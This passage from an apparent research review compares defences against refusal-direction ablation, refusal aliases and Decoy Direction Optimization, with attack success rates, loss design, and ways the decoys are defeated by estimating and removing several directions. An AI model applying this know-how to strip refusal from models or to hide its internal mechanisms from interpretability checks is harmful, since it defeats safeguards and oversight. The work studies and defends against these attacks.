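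The aliases lowered Llama-3's scores slightly, from 70.2% to 68.8% on school mathematics and from 69.1% to 68.8% on MMLU. Gemma-2's scores fell much more, from 56.2% to 33.6% on mathematics and from 74.1% to 69.3% on MMLU. Truong attributes the larger drops to replacing four directions per matrix in Gemma-2, compared with one in Llama-3. This damage could also explain some of the higher refusal score, because a less capable model may start its replies differently.

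### Decoy Direction Optimization

Muhamed and colleagues' method, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), leaves the refusal signal where it is and adds a larger signal beside it. In each of several layers, they change one MLP unit that normally contributes little. The unit now reads a, the component of its input along the refusal direction, and writes along a perpendicular decoy direction u:

added vector = s · β a² σ(βa) · u

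Here σ is again the logistic function, and s and β set the strength. With both equal to 1, the unit adds 0.5 when a is −2, 3.5 when a is 2, and 15.7 when a is 4. Harmful prompts usually have higher values of a, so the decoy makes up most of the difference between the harmful and harmless averages.

A large decoy doesn't by itself protect refusal from ablation. Suppose an edit makes each harmful prompt shift the activation ten units along a decoy direction for every unit along the refusal direction. The difference in means then has a cosine of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, yet ablating it removes the whole shift, including the refusal part. Muhamed and colleagues tried an edit with fixed proportions like these, and ablation with a freshly estimated direction still succeeded 92% of the time. When they rotated the refusal direction instead, ablation succeeded 68% of the time.

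DDO breaks the fixed proportion because the decoy grows roughly with the square of a. The decoys' location probably matters too. In Llama-3-8B, the decoys are in layers 6 to 14, but the layers that support refusal run from 8 to 31, so layers 15 to 31 can add a refusal signal without a decoy. If one of these layers adds (1, 0), ablating the direction of (1, 10) leaves 99% of that signal's squared length.

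The researchers kept the original weights frozen and adjusted only the decoy directions, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The loss has four parts:

- It rewards refusals of harmful prompts.
- It keeps predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.
- It simulates the attack with a newly estimated direction and penalises any change in the output.
- It keeps refusal openings more probable than compliant ones.

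On Llama-3, random decoys reduced attack success only from 85.1% to 72.3%, while optimised decoys reduced it to 1.8%. Attack success was 43.2% when the loss did not include the simulated attack.

### Results and costs

The table compares each original model with its DDO version, in percent. The harmless prompts are ones that sound alarming.

| Model | Attack success under ablation | Harmful requests answered with no attack | Harmless prompts answered |
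|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1 → 1.8 | 3.8 → 0.4 | 94.8 → 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 → 5.0 | 27.0 → 5.0 | 98.0 → 93.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 → 8.0 | 8.5 → 6.2 | 94.8 → 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 → 0.0 | 1.3 → 2.1 | 80.4 → 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 → 0.0 | 40.6 → 5.7 | 94.0 → 92.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 → 2.0 | 26.1 → 0.3 | 96.8 → 90.8 |

General ability changed little. Llama-3 had the largest loss on MMLU, at 1.3 points, and its conversation quality also fell from 7.89 to 7.38 out of 10. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences in the same study. Muhamed and colleagues tried 30 settings for each model, so the total is closer to an hour per model.

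DDO is an imperfect control because it also changed how some models behave when nobody attacks them. Mistral answered far fewer harmful requests after the edit, but the share of its replies containing a standard refusal phrase also fell, from 58% to 18%. It must have been avoiding harm in some other way, so its 0.0% under ablation doesn't show that the original refusal survived. Llama-3 and Gemma-2 are better examples, since their rates of refusal phrases stayed at 95% and 93%. But even on Llama-3, the success rate of jailbreaks that optimise the wording of the prompt fell from 27.7% to 1.7%. Those attacks never estimate a direction, so the edit probably strengthened refusal as well as hiding its direction.

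### How hidden the direction is

In the middle layers of the edited Qwen3, Mistral and Yi models, the estimated direction had a cosine similarity between −0.05 and 0.05 with the original one. Someone who compared just these directions would conclude that the refusal mechanism had been replaced, although the edit changed only one MLP unit per layer. Using more prompts didn't help. On Llama-3, attack success stayed between 6% and 12% as each set grew from 32 to 1,024 prompts. An estimated direction can therefore be stable across different samples of prompts and still be wrong.

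Removing more directions weakened the protection. In a separate test on Llama-3, attacks succeeded 4% of the time when they ablated one direction per layer, 39% with 16, and 79% with 32. A standard attack on the original model succeeded 80% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues also built a version with more varied decoys to resist repeated estimation. Attack success on this version rose from zero in the first round to 65% in the fifth, which is between the worst results for ReFAT and circuit breakers. An automated search over weight edits succeeded 18.0% of the time against the basic version and 88.7% against the original model.

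Difference in means can fail to find the refusal direction in a model that still computes refusal much as it did before, so a failed extraction is not enough to show that training produced a different mechanism.

### Telling a hidden direction from a different mechanism

Some further tests would give different results in the two cases.

| Test | If the direction is only hidden | If refusal works differently or has backups | Reported for aliases | Reported for DDO |
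|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the original direction or the known aliases | Refusal collapses | Refusal persists | No | No |
| Search for a direction by its effect on refusal | One direction removes most refusal | No single direction does | No | No |
| Patch individual components | The same ones matter as before the edit | Others matter, or none matters alone | No | No |
| Estimate and remove several directions | Refusal falls once the decoys are gone | Refusal falls once every mechanism is gone | No | Yes |

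Only one of these tests appears in either paper, and it is the least informative, because refusal can fall gradually in both cases. For DDO, the most useful test would be to ablate the direction taken from the model before the edit. If that removed refusal as easily as it does in the original model, the edited model would still be refusing mainly through the old mechanism. This test would not work for refusal aliases, since Truong deliberately moved the signal off that direction. Truong would have to ablate the aliases instead, and only the person who made the edit knows them.

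Both papers assume that the attacker never gets the original weights, so their security goals gave little reason to run this test. Truong acknowledges that the aliases make refusal harder to locate but no stronger, and does not test iterative searches or nonlinear probes. Muhamed and colleagues leave estimators other than difference in means to future work.

Some trained models already show signs of a hidden direction. Llama-3 with circuit breakers, for example, was far more vulnerable to ablation of the original chat model's direction than to ablation of its own. Rerouting can produce large-norm activations, which might outweigh the refusal signal in the average as a decoy does. ReFAT could also encourage hiding, because a model could satisfy the training objective either by making the estimate of its current direction misleading or by developing a second refusal mechanism. The pressure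 to hide the direction is weaker than in DDO, which optimises directly against the estimate, and the poor results with random decoys suggest that effective hiding rarely happens by chance.

Resistance in newer models should be interpreted with the same caution. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found that resistance had not risen uniformly. Resistance depended on the pair, the removal method and the search budget.
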